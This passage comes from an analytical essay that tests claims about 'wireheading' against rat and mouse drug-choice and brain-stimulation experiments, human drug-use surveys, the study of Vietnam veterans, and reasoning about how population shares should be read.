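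### Working hard for the reward they don't choose

Another common way to measure how much an animal wants a reward is to offer it alone and require more work for each delivery until the animal gives up. The most work the animal completes for one delivery is its breakpoint. One would expect rats to have a higher breakpoint for the reward they choose when offered both.

Cantin and colleagues found the opposite in a group of 29 rats. The average breakpoint for cocaine was twice that for sweet water, and about two thirds of the rats worked harder for cocaine. Yet when both levers were available, only five of the 29 preferred cocaine. The ranking of the two rewards therefore depended on whether it was based on breakpoints or choices.

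To see where the conflict comes from, suppose that a rat presses for a reward as long as the reward is worth more than the effort. If it makes 50 presses for cocaine but won't make 50 for sweet water, then it seems that:

value of cocaine > cost of 50 presses > value of sweet water

But the same rat takes the sweet water when each reward requires two presses, which suggests that it values the sweet water more. The two results probably don't contradict each other, because 50 presses are probably easier for a rat working for cocaine. Cocaine is a stimulant, and after several doses in quick succession, the drug in the rat's body makes it more active. The rat may therefore press the lever more without valuing the next dose more.

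The researchers tested this by imposing a ten-minute pause after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect of a dose to wear off. In 23 new rats, the pause lowered the breakpoint for cocaine to about the level for sweet water, which didn't change. But when these rats could choose between the two, they still strongly preferred the sweet water, so the stimulant effect explains only part of the discrepancy.

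Twelve rats with about six months' experience of both levers had an average breakpoint of 65 presses for cocaine and 32 for sweet water. In a further test, the researchers presented both levers but disconnected them, so that pressing either one did nothing. With no fresh cocaine to make them more active, the rats pressed the sweet-water lever more than the cocaine lever, especially in the first three minutes, so their effort now matched their choices.

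Some of the remaining discrepancy may arise because a breakpoint measures a reward against the other things an animal could do, and a bare box offers few of them. The bar-pressing that made Olds and Milner's rats famous also measures reward relative to the alternatives.

### Heroin after long exposure

The proponent and the critic argued about heroin, not cocaine. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) describes a similar experiment with heroin, in which the rats' history of drug use made much more difference. Of the rats that had taken the least heroin, 11 per cent preferred it to saccharin water, compared with 51 per cent of those that had taken the most, after several weeks with six to nine hours of access a day. The 51 per cent is more than three times the corresponding share for cocaine.

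The rats may have become dependent and chosen heroin partly to relieve withdrawal. The review *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* reports that monkeys choose opioids more often during withdrawal, and that morphine blocks this increase. But the rats' stronger preference for heroin lasted after they had recovered from acute withdrawal, so relief from it cannot be the only reason.

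The increase may also partly reflect pre-existing differences between the rats. The experimenters set how many hours each rat had access to heroin, but the rat controlled how much it took. If some rats liked heroin more from the beginning, they would tend to end up in the group with the highest consumption, and they would choose heroin more often even if exposure had changed nothing. Comparing rats by past consumption cannot separate this explanation from an effect of exposure, although the effect of longer access suggests that exposure does matter.

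If exposure does create the preference, the rats' choice of heroin reveals little about what they wanted beforehand. The 51 per cent figure would then come from animals that the drug had altered, much as Hibbard expected methamphetamine to alter him. A proponent could reply that the market for wirehead options grows this way in practice, but that claim is about how the options change their users.

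### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

Heroin and cocaine have many effects besides reward. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) at the University of Geneva tested something much closer to literal wireheading. They used a virus to make dopamine neurons in the midbrains of mice respond to light, and implanted an optical fibre just above them. The mice could press one lever for pulses of laser light, which made those neurons fire, or another for a drop of a fatty solution that mice like very much.

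Each mouse first learned what both levers did. A two-second light or tone showed which reward was available, and then the lever appeared. The reward arrived five seconds after the mouse pressed the lever. In the choice trials, both signals and both levers appeared together. The mice had as much ordinary food and water as they wanted in their home cages.

The first experiment used weak stimulation of two short bursts of light. The researchers used a clustering program to group the mice by their choices and by how reliably and quickly they pressed. Of 68 mice, 39.7 per cent preferred the food, 19.1 per cent preferred the stimulation, and 41.2 per cent had no clear preference.

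The researchers then increased the stimulation from two bursts to thirty for 27 of the mice, while keeping the food the same. Fourteen switched to the stimulation, seven had preferred it all along, and six kept choosing food. The share of these mice choosing stimulation rose from about a quarter to more than three quarters.

The table gives the numbers of mice in each of Pascoli and colleagues' choice experiments. Some mice took part in more than one.

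| Alternative to the fatty drop | Preferred food | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stimulation (2 bursts) | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Weak stimulation, after a month of extra training | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Strong stimulation (30 bursts), after choosing with the weak version | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Strong stimulation, another group | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Strong stimulation with a risk of shock, same group | 18 | 0 | 9 |
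| Low dose of cocaine | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| High dose of cocaine | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| High dose of cocaine, after choosing with weak stimulation | 14 | 0 | 15 |

On LessWrong, the proponent had said that more people choose wirehead options as the options improve. Something very similar happened in these mice, and it happened with cocaine too. None of the 25 mice offered a low dose belonged to a group that preferred it to food, but 27 of the 49 offered a high dose did. These results support the proponent most clearly because the researchers changed the strength of the reward without changing what the mice had to do to get it.

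Some animals, though, might keep choosing food however strong the stimulus. The six mice that kept choosing it were offered fifteen times as many bursts as before, and it is unclear whether they would have switched for sixty. All 27 mice in another group preferred the strong version, which suggests that few mice hold out for food, but also that the share varies a good deal between groups given the same offer. The earlier group had already spent many trials choosing between food and the weak version, and some of those mice may have got used to pressing for food.

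Another 29 mice received at least 500 further trials with weak stimulation over a month, but their preferences did not shift towards it. Those without a clear preference shifted slightly towards food. Some theories of addiction predict instead that the stimulation should become steadily more attractive, because it produces a burst of dopamine every time, whereas the dopamine response to a predictable drop of food fades. The result contrasts with the heroin experiment and suggests that repeatedly activating dopamine neurons is not always enough to make an animal prefer the activation.

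The amount of dopamine that the stimulation released didn't explain the differences between mice either. A light-based sensor showed that weak stimulation produced about the same dopamine response in mice that chose it and mice that didn't. But mice with a stronger dopamine response to the signal that came before a reward, whether food or stimulation, tended to choose that reward. The mice were nearly identical genetically, so inherited differences probably don't explain why some valued the same stimulation more than others did.

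This evidence also bears on whether different wirehead options can sensibly be added together, as the proponent did in saying that they are fairly widespread in total. The researchers gave 29 mice a choice between a fatty solution and weak stimulation, and later a choice between the same solution and a high dose of cocaine. Mice with a stronger preference for stimulation also tended to have a stronger preference for cocaine (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean exactly the same order). Some mice may have a general taste for direct reward, or some may not like fat much, which would have tended to make them choose the other lever in both experiments. Separating these explanations would require changing the food between the two tests.

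### The effect of a small shock

The 27 mice, all of which had preferred strong stimulation, then received a mild electric shock to the feet every third time they chose stimulation. Two thirds switched to food, and one third continued to prefer stimulation.

Someone who saw only the trials with shocks would correctly report that most of the mice preferred food. They might then guess that most of the mice would also refuse stimulation without shocks, and they would be wrong about every mouse that switched. Similarly, the proponent's best reply to people who point out that hardly anyone uses heroin is that more people might choose it if it did no harm.

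The drawback wasn't decisive for every mouse, since nine accepted the shocks. Pascoli and colleagues also measured persistence with no food available, and about half of 124 mice kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks. Between 10 and 15 per cent of these persistent mice nevertheless chose food over punished stimulation when they had the option, so an animal can look compulsive partly because it has no alternative.

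Breakpoints were again a poor guide to what mice would give up or endure for stimulation. Among 91 of the Geneva mice, how much harder a mouse worked for strong stimulation than for food did not predict how often it chose stimulation. Pascoli and colleagues think this is probably because nearly all the mice strongly preferred stimulation, which left little variation to predict. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in another group of self-stimulating mice. Some stopped self-stimulating when shocks began and others continued, but the two groups had worked about equally hard for stimulation beforehand.

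### Waiting a few seconds

The mice were much keener on cocaine than Ahmed's rats had been. The species and the alternative on offer were different, but the rats' choices may also reflect how slowly cocaine took effect rather than how rewarding it was. The sweet water reached a rat's tongue within two seconds of a lever press, while the first visible reaction to cocaine took about six. According to *Cocaine Serves as a Peripheral Interoceptive Conditioned Stimulus*, a delay of even one second can greatly weaken a reward's effect on behaviour. Speed matters for drugs in general. *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* notes that injecting or smoking a drug is more rewarding than swallowing it, even when a comparable amount reaches the blood.

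Lenoir and colleagues considered this explanation in 2007 and thought they had ruled it out. When they delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, the rats chose it slightly less often but still preferred it to cocaine. In 2021, Ahmed's group added the same increasing delay to both rewards, and the rats shifted to cocaine (Canchy, Girardeau and colleagues, *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice*). The researchers concluded that cocaine is the larger reward, and that rats usually choose the sweet water because cocaine takes longer to act.

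It may seem strange that an equal delay should favour one of the rewards. It can do so if each extra second matters less when the wait is already long. A common way to model this is to divide the size of a reward by one plus the delay in seconds. In a made-up example, sweet water has size 10 and arrives at once, while cocaine has size 15 but its full effect takes 30 seconds:

| | Sweet water | Cocaine |
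|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 15 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.48 |
| 18 seconds added to the water only | 10 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.53 | 15 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.48 |
| 120 seconds added to both | 10 ÷ 121 ≈ 0.083 | 15 ÷ 151 ≈ 0.099 |

A rat that followed this rule would choose the water in the first two rows and the cocaine in the third, as the rats did in both experiments.

The example works only because the effective delay for cocaine is longer than 18 seconds. If the rats found cocaine more rewarding and its effect arrived after six seconds, they should have chosen it over sweet water that came after 18 seconds. So either the part of the effect that matters to a rat comes well after the first visible reaction, or something besides delay kept the rats from choosing cocaine. The first explanation is quite possible, since Pascoli and colleagues found that dopamine in their mice surged several seconds after a cocaine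 infusion began and stayed high for minutes.

On this interpretation, the preference of 94 per cent of the rats for sweet water is better evidence of their impatience than of how much they enjoy cocaine. A perfected wirehead device would presumably act at once, as the laser did in Geneva. The laser was also slightly more convenient for the mice, since getting the fat meant walking to the spout.

### Price, sex and company

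Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, gave rats up to 21 choices in a row between cocaine and a sugar pellet. Cocaine always required three presses, but the number required for sugar rose from one to fifty within a single session. The rats mostly took sugar in the early trials and cocaine in the later ones, so their apparent preference depended on when in the session it was measured.

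The researchers then withheld food for a day before the session, stopped the cocaine lever from delivering cocaine, or, in a separate group, played a burst of loud noise with each cocaine choice. Male rats chose sugar more often in all three cases, but female rats did not. This is a reason for caution about the Bordeaux experiments with saccharin and cocaine, in which Lenoir and colleagues and Cantin and colleagues used only males. Pascoli and colleagues used both sexes and found only small differences, with females slightly more inclined towards direct reward.

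Company may affect the choice more than either price or sex. Nowak and colleagues mention reports that rats readily give up stimulants, alcohol and opioids for social interaction or tasty food. None of the light-stimulation experiments described above offered a companion as an option. The Geneva mice also lived alone after surgery, while the Bordeaux rats lived in twos and threes. We don't know how many of the mice would have chosen thirty bursts of light if the alternative had been time with another mouse. This is a large gap, because many people's reasons for refusing to wirehead involve other people.

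### What a mouse gives up

The mice that chose stimulation gave up little each time. They missed a 24-microlitre drop of fat, about half the size of an ordinary drop of water, and could eat as much as they liked when they got home. Their choices show that they valued one more burst of stimulation above one more drop, but not that they would exchange all their food for unlimited stimulation. Under the bounded utility model that the critic proposed on LessWrong, an animal could choose stimulation in every trial of this experiment and still refuse a device that left no time for anything else.

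Lenoir and colleagues cite older studies in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, however much food was available, even after severe weight loss. That looks much more like the popular image of a wirehead. But the food was usually unsweetened, and in studies that used lightly sweetened pellets, the monkeys had to work ten times as hard for food as for cocaine. In one experiment without this imbalance, all the monkeys still preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Primates may find cocaine more attractive than rats do, which would make rats a misleading guide to people.

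There is also some doubt about whether the animals compare their options at all. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards* (Vandaele, Lenoir and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two models. In the first, the animal weighs the rewards against each other. In the second, each lever separately prompts a response, and the animal presses whichever lever prompts it first. The inexperienced rats in the 2007 experiment were much quicker to press for sweet water than for cocaine when each was offered alone. If the second model is right, such rats would nearly always press for water first when they saw both levers, without having ranked the rewards. Economists could still fit a utility function to their choices, but it would only describe which of two habits was faster.

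Even if the animals compare their options, their choices can't distinguish hedonism from rival theories. Cantin and colleagues remark that if female rats always preferred their pups to cocaine, nobody would call it addiction, because caring for pups is normal behaviour. A hedonist would agree and add that caring for pups must feel better than cocaine. Ben, in the earlier example, could show he wasn't a hedonist by turning down the harmless drug, because he knew it offered more pleasure than Tetris. But a rat learns what an option is like by trying it, so whatever it chooses, we can always suppose that option felt better.

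We also can't safely infer that the mice chose the laser because it felt wonderful, though they may have. The experiment measured lever presses and dopamine, and dopamine may have more to do with wanting a reward than with enjoying it. If Sotala is right about what Olds and Milner were stimulating, a mouse might work for the light, choose it over food and accept shocks to get it without enjoying it much.

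## What can be inferred when only a minority chooses an option?

The proponent on LessWrong conceded that only a minority of people prefer any given wirehead option, but neither side said how large the minorities were. Even small minorities would not settle the matter in the critic's favour. If 10 per cent of people choose an option, it doesn't follow that the other 90 per cent dislike it, or that the 10 per cent want it above all else.

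### How many people use heroin, and how many become dependent

An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of the world's population aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Of these, 256 million used cannabis and 63 million used opioids. Even fewer people use heroin. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global and regional trends in opiate use* puts past-year use of opiates, meaning heroin and other drugs made from opium, at 0.57 per cent.

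The rate is 0.96 per cent for men and 0.15 per cent for women. If these rates measured preferences, men would seem to like opiates about six times as much as women do. At a presentation of the same data at the United Nations (2026), an official said that men more often start taking drugs because of peer pressure or in search of sensation, while women more often want to treat pain or mental health problems, and face more stigma for it. The count of users doesn't distinguish a woman who takes an opioid for back pain from a man who takes one for a thrill.

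In the United States, 581,000 people aged 12 or over (0.2 per cent) used heroin in 2025, and 6.9 million (2.4 per cent) misused prescription opioids, according to the *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) from SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the survey. Both figures understate the demand for strong opioids, because SAMHSA leaves illegally made fentanyl out of its totals, and fentanyl has replaced much of the heroin on the American market.

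Most people who try a drug don't become dependent on it, with nicotine as the main exception. The table combines figures from several studies, and a dash means the studies give no figure.

| Drug | Dependent within a year of first use | Within ten years | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | – | – | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23–38% | – | 26% |
| Alcohol | 1% | 12–13% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 5.5% | 15–16% | – |
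| Cannabis | 1.5% | 8% | 8.9% |

The one-year and ten-year figures for alcohol, cocaine and cannabis appear in *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk*. The figures in the last column, except heroin's, appear in *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain*. The heroin figures come from a 2018 study that Drug Policy Facts quotes. The 26 per cent is an average of three older national surveys. It looks odd beside the one-year range, because the share of users who ever become dependent cannot be smaller than the share who do so within a year. MSUToday's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018), the university's own account of the study, says the earlier estimates were too low.

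The proportion also depends on the definition used. Reason's *Heroin Users Are Less Likely to Be Dependent* reports on a survey in which 43 per cent of people who had ever used heroin had at some point experienced a "substance use disorder", a category that includes abuse as well as dependence.

Dependence is a poor measure of how much people enjoy a drug. By that measure, cigarettes would be far more pleasurable than heroin. Nicotine is legal, cheap and easy to take all day, which gives people many more chances to form a habit.

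Gaming disorder is less common than dependence on most of these drugs. The World Health Organization defines it as a loss of control over gaming that continues despite serious harm, normally for at least a year. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated that about 3 per cent of people have it, or about 2 per cent when only studies with stricter sampling are included. By industry estimates, more than three billion people play video games, so the great majority of players apparently fit gaming around the rest of their lives. Anyone who cites World of Warcraft as a wirehead option has to decide whether to count all its players or only the few who can't stop.

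### Veterans who came home from Vietnam

The share of people who use heroin depends heavily on where they are. The best-known evidence comes from Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, who studied American soldiers returning from Vietnam. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and pure enough to smoke. The US government had begun testing soldiers' urine before they flew home and wanted to know what would happen to those who tested positive.

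Robins drew two samples from the enlisted Army men who returned in September 1971, one at random and one from those who had tested positive for opiates on departure. Her team interviewed about 900 men 8 to 12 months after their return and collected urine samples, which broadly supported what the men said. A later round of interviews covered the first three years at home.

Almost half the men in the random sample had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth said they had been addicted there. Of those who had been addicted, only 5 per cent became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12 per cent within three years, even briefly. Yet about half of them used the drug at least once after their return.

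Researchers have disagreed ever since about what this shows. Some doubt that the men were as dependent as ordinary heroin addicts, since most had smoked the drug for less than a year and many had never used it before the war. The Army also made those who tested positive go through withdrawal before they could leave, which gave them a strong incentive to stop. Others emphasise the change of surroundings. The men had left behind boredom, fear and the friends they used heroin with, and at home the drug was expensive, weak and usually injected. Robins argued that their recovery was not a fluke, and that doctors had become too pessimistic about heroin because they saw only users who came for treatment.

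All of these explanations count against treating the share of people who choose an option as a measure of what people value. The same men had a high rate of addiction in one place and a low rate in another. It is hard to believe that what they valued in life changed when they went home, but the options available to them certainly did.

Both sides of the LessWrong dispute can cite the study in support. The proponent could note that nearly half the men tried an opiate when heroin was cheap and pure and the alternatives were bad. The critic could answer that most of the addicted men did not become addicted again once they had their families and jobs back, although they knew how the drug felt. But Anna, the pure hedonist from the earlier example, might have done the same, because heroin cost more and caused more trouble at home than it had in Vietnam.

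Civilians who become dependent also tend to stop, but usually more slowly. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed a group of Australians, of whom 97.6 per cent were dependent on heroin at the start. After 18 to 20 years, 14.5 per cent were still dependent. Many had given up heroin without giving up drugs, as 83 per cent of the group had used some other substance in the preceding month.

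### Two populations with the same share

Suppose 10 per cent of people choose some option on any given evening. At least two very different populations could produce this result. In a **uniform population**, everybody leans against the option but has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it each evening, perhaps because they like it only in a certain mood. In a **divided population**, a tenth of people always choose it and the rest never do. Someone who surveys a single evening will find 10 per cent in both.

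We can tell the two populations apart by watching the same people for ten evenings. If the evenings are independent, each member of the uniform population has a 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, chance of choosing the option every time. Among eight billion such people, we should expect fewer than one to do so, whereas a tenth of the divided population would.

| Times chosen in ten evenings | Uniform population | Divided population |
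|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.9% | 90% |
| Once | 38.7% | 0% |
| Twice | 19.4% | 0% |
| Three to nine times | 7.0% | 0% |
| Every time | one in ten billion | 10% |

The difference matters for the claim that only a minority prefer wirehead options. In the uniform population, about 65 per cent of people choose the option at least once in ten evenings, so a proponent could fairly say that it tempts most people. In the divided population, nine tenths of people never choose it, and a psychological hedonist has to explain why. Real populations are presumably mixtures, with some people who never choose the option, some who always do and many who sometimes do.

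Official surveys rarely publish ten observations of the same people, but they cover both the past month and the past year, which allows a rough version of the test. In SAMHSA's 2025 survey, 412,000 Americans, or 0.14 per cent, had used heroin in the past month. If everyone had the same 0.14 per cent chance of using it each month, independently of earlier months, about 1.7 per cent, or 4.9 million people, would use it at least once in a year. The actual figure was 581,000. This looks much more like the divided population, with mostly the same people using heroin month after month. The rats that preferred cocaine to sweet water also seemed to be a distinct group.

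People who choose the option every evening may not always have had unusual preferences. In a hypothetical third population, everyone starts with the same one-in-ten chance of choosing it each evening, but anyone who chooses it once is hooked and chooses it every evening afterwards. A tenth of people will choose it on all ten evenings, as in the divided population, even though they started out no different from their neighbours. To tell the two populations apart, an observer has to look at when people begin. In the divided population nobody starts after the first evening, whereas in the third population new users keep appearing, and 65 per cent of people have started by the tenth evening.

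SAMHSA estimated that only 5,000 Americans first used heroin in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the year's users. That would suggest a fairly fixed group of users, at least in the short run, but the estimate is extremely shaky. The survey rests on 60,447 interviews, according to Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact*, so 5,000 people out of 290 million correspond to about one respondent. For an earlier period, MSUToday reports 300 to 520 new users a day, or more than 100,000 a year. The number also depends on what dealers sell, so the low figure may partly reflect people starting on fentanyl instead.

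Data on quitting also count against the idea that a fixed minority of users want a drug above everything else and will never give it up. In *Addiction and Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman uses a national survey of more than 42,000 Americans to estimate how long people who become dependent on a drug stay that way. He finds that a roughly constant proportion of those still dependent quit each year, as we should expect if they all had about the same chance of quitting in any given year. If some would soon stop and others never would, the rate should fall over time as the first group quit and left the second behind. The evidence isn't conclusive, since users may become more willing to quit as they age, which could hide such a difference between them.

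### Adding minorities together

The proponent fell back on the claim that wirehead options are fairly widespread in total. Suppose 8 per cent of people use each of five options. The share who use at least one is 8 per cent if the same people use all five, and 40 per cent if nobody uses more than one. If using one option makes a person neither more nor less likely to use another, the share is about 34 per cent, because 0.92⁵, or about 66 per cent, use none.

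Many people who use one illicit drug also use another. Adding up the past-year users of each drug in SAMHSA's survey gives 96.3 million, but only 69.8 million people used any illicit drug. Of those, 61.6 million used marijuana. The user counts for the other eight categories, from hallucinogens to heroin, total nearly 35 million, but only 8.2 million people used drugs in these categories without also using marijuana.

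Legal drugs show a similar pattern. In the past month, 44.4 per cent of Americans aged 12 or over drank alcohol, 16.2 per cent used tobacco, 10.1 per cent vaped nicotine and 16.4 per cent used an illicit drug, according to Drug Policy Facts' *General Past-Month Substance Use in the US*. These figures add up to 87 per cent, but only 56 per cent of people used at least one of the substances. If using each substance were independent of using the others, the share would have been 65 per cent.

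The overlap is greatest among people with the most serious habits. *An Epidemiologic Analysis of Co-Occurring Alcohol and Tobacco Use and Disorders* reports on an older American survey in which 12.7 per cent of men who had never drunk alcohol used tobacco, compared with 66.3 per cent of men dependent on alcohol. For women the figures were 8.0 and 59.7 per cent. *Investigating predictors of problematic alcohol, cannabis, and nicotine use* cites research in which dependent drug users reported using more than three substances on average.

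The overlap may arise because some people have a general taste for direct reward, as some of the Geneva mice may have had, or because they share circumstances such as stress, poverty or friends who smoke and drink. Some of the overlap may also come from the drugs themselves, since the same paper cites findings that smoking tobacco increases the urge to smoke cannabis.

Whatever the cause, a larger total supports the proponent's case less than it seems to. In the example with five options, the total reaches 40 per cent only if everyone counted uses one option and turns down the other four, like the Tetris player who won't go near heroin. If these people wanted reward as such, regardless of its source, we might expect more of them to take up a second option, though a hedonist could reply that each has found the one that suits them best. The people who behave most like committed wireheads use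 several options at once, and the more common they are, the closer the total falls to 8 per cent.

### Heroin, FarmVille and novels

The total also depends on which options go into it. SAMHSA's figures for 2025 show how quickly it grows with the definition:

| What counts as a wirehead option | Americans aged 12 or over who used one in the past year |
|---|---|
| Heroin | 0.2% |
| Any illicit drug | 24.0% |
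| Any illicit drug or nicotine | 38.1% |
| Any illicit drug, nicotine or alcohol | 68.5% |

Depending on the definition, someone can report that almost nobody chooses wirehead options or that two thirds of people do. The proponent's list included FarmVille as well as drugs. Adding other video games would raise the total further, and it is difficult to find a principle that includes FarmVille but excludes everything else people do for fun.

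LessWrong's wide definition of wireheading covers counterfeit pleasures, so it includes FarmVille, whose players enjoy a harvest that produces no food. By the same standard, it includes novels, whose readers enjoy the company of people who don't exist, and sad songs, which can move listeners who have lost nobody. If novels and music count, nearly everyone uses wirehead options. The claim that people choose them is then true but uninteresting, because reading a novel doesn't show that someone would give up their marriage for an electrode.

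A narrower principle would count only things that act on the brain chemically or electrically. That excludes games and novels, but it includes coffee, as well as antidepressants and painkillers that people take to get back to work. Another principle would count only activities that crowd out the rest of a person's life. That captures some of what people fear about wireheading, but it excludes the casual FarmVille player and may include the overworked man from Alexander's essay.

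A proponent of the argument would have to count only people who want the rewarding feeling itself, which no survey of users measures. The 68.5 per cent includes both someone who drinks wine alone to feel numb and someone who drinks it at a wedding. The clear cases make up a very small share, and any group large enough to be a majority includes many people who plainly want something besides the feeling.

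### Most users and most use

The share of people who choose something can also differ greatly from their share of the hours, money or quantity involved. Suppose 90 people play a game for one hour a week and 10 people play it for 40 hours. Those 10 account for 400 of the 490 hours, or 82 per cent. An observer who looked only at hours might conclude that people find the game irresistible, even though nine out of ten players stop after an hour each week.

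In *Paying the Tab* (2007), the economist Philip Cook estimates that the heaviest-drinking tenth of American adults drink more than half of all the alcohol, averaging about ten drinks a day, while about 30 per cent of adults don't drink at all. Survey respondents report only about half as much alcohol as is sold, so Cook roughly doubled everyone's answers. This doesn't change the top tenth's share, but that share could be wrong if heavy and light drinkers underreport to different degrees.

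Alcohol sales also come disproportionately from a small minority. Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018), in *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?*, attribute 23 per cent of alcohol revenue to the 4 per cent of people who drink at harmful levels.

Spending on games can be even more concentrated. Swrve, which sells marketing software to mobile app makers, reported in 2014 that 0.15 per cent of players generated half the revenue from purchases inside free mobile games. The biggest spenders need not be the people who enjoy a game most. In *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021), Close, Spicer and colleagues found that among people who buy loot boxes, which are randomised prizes inside video games, high spending went together with signs of problem gambling and not with high income.

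Measuring consumption by volume gives the most weight to the heaviest users, whose choices are the hardest to interpret. A dependent drinker's tenth drink may relieve withdrawal rather than add pleasure, and heavy users develop tolerance, so they need more to get the same effect. Counting people avoids this problem, but it treats someone who drinks a glass of champagne at New Year the same as someone who drinks a bottle of vodka a day.

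The lighter users deserve more attention than they got on LessWrong. Most of them could have another drink or play for another hour but choose to stop. This fits the critic's bounded utility model, but it doesn't refute hedonism, because a hedonist would also stop to avoid a hangover or when the game became dull.

### Would people choose it if they tried it?

Wei Dai's ice cream example suggests an objection to drawing conclusions from these small shares, which is that most people who refuse heroin have never tried it. SAMHSA found in its 2024 US survey that 2.3 per cent of people had ever used it. John Stuart Mill provided a basis for the objection in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers. On that view, the 97.7 per cent who have never used heroin aren't qualified to compare it with other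 pleasures.

However, the behaviour of people who have tried heroin gives the proponent little support. Only roughly one in ten of those who had ever tried it had used it in the past year, or 0.2 per cent of the population. The share is similar for cocaine, which 14.7 per cent of the population had ever used and 1.5 per cent had used in the past year. For marijuana, presumably a milder pleasure, it was nearly half. People who try heroin are probably keener on the idea than average, so if everyone tried it, the share who continued might well be lower.

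These comparisons make the critic's case look somewhat stronger than it is. The survey leaves out people who died of an overdose and people in prison. The heroin figure also misses some former heroin users who have moved to fentanyl. And many people stop because the drug was harming their health or finances.

The proponent also faces a problem with the people who continue using heroin. On most of the estimates above, only about a quarter to two fifths of people who have ever used it become dependent, but the proportion with a serious problem is much higher among current users. According to *Vital Signs*, 2.6 in every 1,000 Americans used heroin in a typical year between 2011 and 2013, and 1.9 in every 1,000 met the criteria for abuse or dependence, nearly three quarters of the users. Someone who asks current users whether heroin is worth it will therefore hear mostly from people whom the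 drug may have changed.

Mill's test assumes that experience informs the judge without otherwise changing them. If the experience also creates a craving, the judge's preferences afterwards may differ from those they had when asked to choose. Sotala had the same worry about asking people who are already wireheaded. In the blog post *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman avoids the problem by counting only the preferences people have now.

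Critics shouldn't dismiss everyone who likes an option after trying it just because the experience changed them. People who learn to love opera have changed too, and few would say their opinion of opera is worthless. Heroin users' testimony is suspect because the drug can make them want more whether or not they still enjoy it.

A fairer test would let people experience the option, wait until its effects had worn off, and then ask them to choose again. The returning soldiers came closer to this than most heroin users, because those who tested positive had already been through withdrawal. Many of the men who had been addicted took heroin again at home, so they evidently still found it attractive, but few became dependent on it again.

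## Does a rising market share show where preferences lead?

On LessWrong, the proponent said that wirehead options were gaining market share and that more people choose them as they improve. The proponent presumably infers that the options will keep improving, so a perfect one would eventually attract nearly everyone. On this reasoning, nearly everyone must already prefer wireheading, but today's products are too poor to reveal it.

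Ted Castronova made a similar forecast in *Exodus to the Virtual World*. He expected more and more people to spend many hours in virtual worlds. According to Koster's *Should virtual worlds change the real?*, Castronova argues in the book that many more people will choose the way things work in World of Warcraft over the way they work in real life.

The Geneva mice provide some support for the argument, since far more of them chose stimulation over food when the stimulation became stronger. But nothing else changed for the mice, whereas in human markets prices, laws, working hours and other people's habits also change as products improve.

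### Which shares are rising?

Whether a share is rising depends on the product, and on whether one counts people, hours or money.

Heavy cannabis use has risen sharply in the United States. In *Changes in Self-Reported Cannabis Use in the United States from 1979 to 2022* (2024), Jonathan Caulkins found that fewer than 1 million Americans used cannabis daily or nearly every day in 1992. By 2022 nearly 18 million did, more than drank alcohol that often. Short video has also spread quickly. Of the 1,713 American college students surveyed in July 2023 for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), 66 per cent had used TikTok in the past month. TikTok hadn't existed ten years earlier.

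Hours spent playing games are more informative than the number of players. American men in their twenties spent 2.1 hours a week on games in 2004–07 and 3.9 in 2014–17, according to *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021).

Reports on gambling usually measure it in money. The American Gaming Association, which represents the casino industry, reported that sports betting companies kept nearly $14 billion of their customers' bets in 2024, about a quarter more than in 2023. Most of this betting is online, and a few heavy losers may account for much of the rise.

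Other shares have fallen. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 12 per cent did in 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Gallup found that 54 per cent of American adults drank alcohol in 2025, down from 67 per cent in 2022 and the lowest share since it began asking in 1939. Fewer Americans used even heroin, the proponent's leading example, in 2025 than in the early 2010s.

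Opioid deaths also fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, to roughly 55,000, according to the CDC. But deaths don't measure how many people choose opioids or how much they use. Deaths can fall because an antidote is easier to get, because dealers sell a weaker product, or because many of the people most at risk have already died.

Some of the declines are partly due to substitution. Many people who would once have smoked now vape nicotine, and fentanyl has replaced some heroin use. Some of the increases are substitution too, since people who take up cannabis may drink less. So it isn't clear whether the total share of people who use at least one wirehead option is rising. Several options are quickly gaining users, while cigarettes and alcohol, which used to have far more users than any illicit drug, are losing them.

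### Why a share can rise while preferences stay fixed

Suppose a hundred people would each pay a different whole number of dollars, from 1 to 100, for an evening with some device. If the price falls from $91 to $41, the share of people who buy it rises from 10% to 60%, although nobody likes it any better than before.

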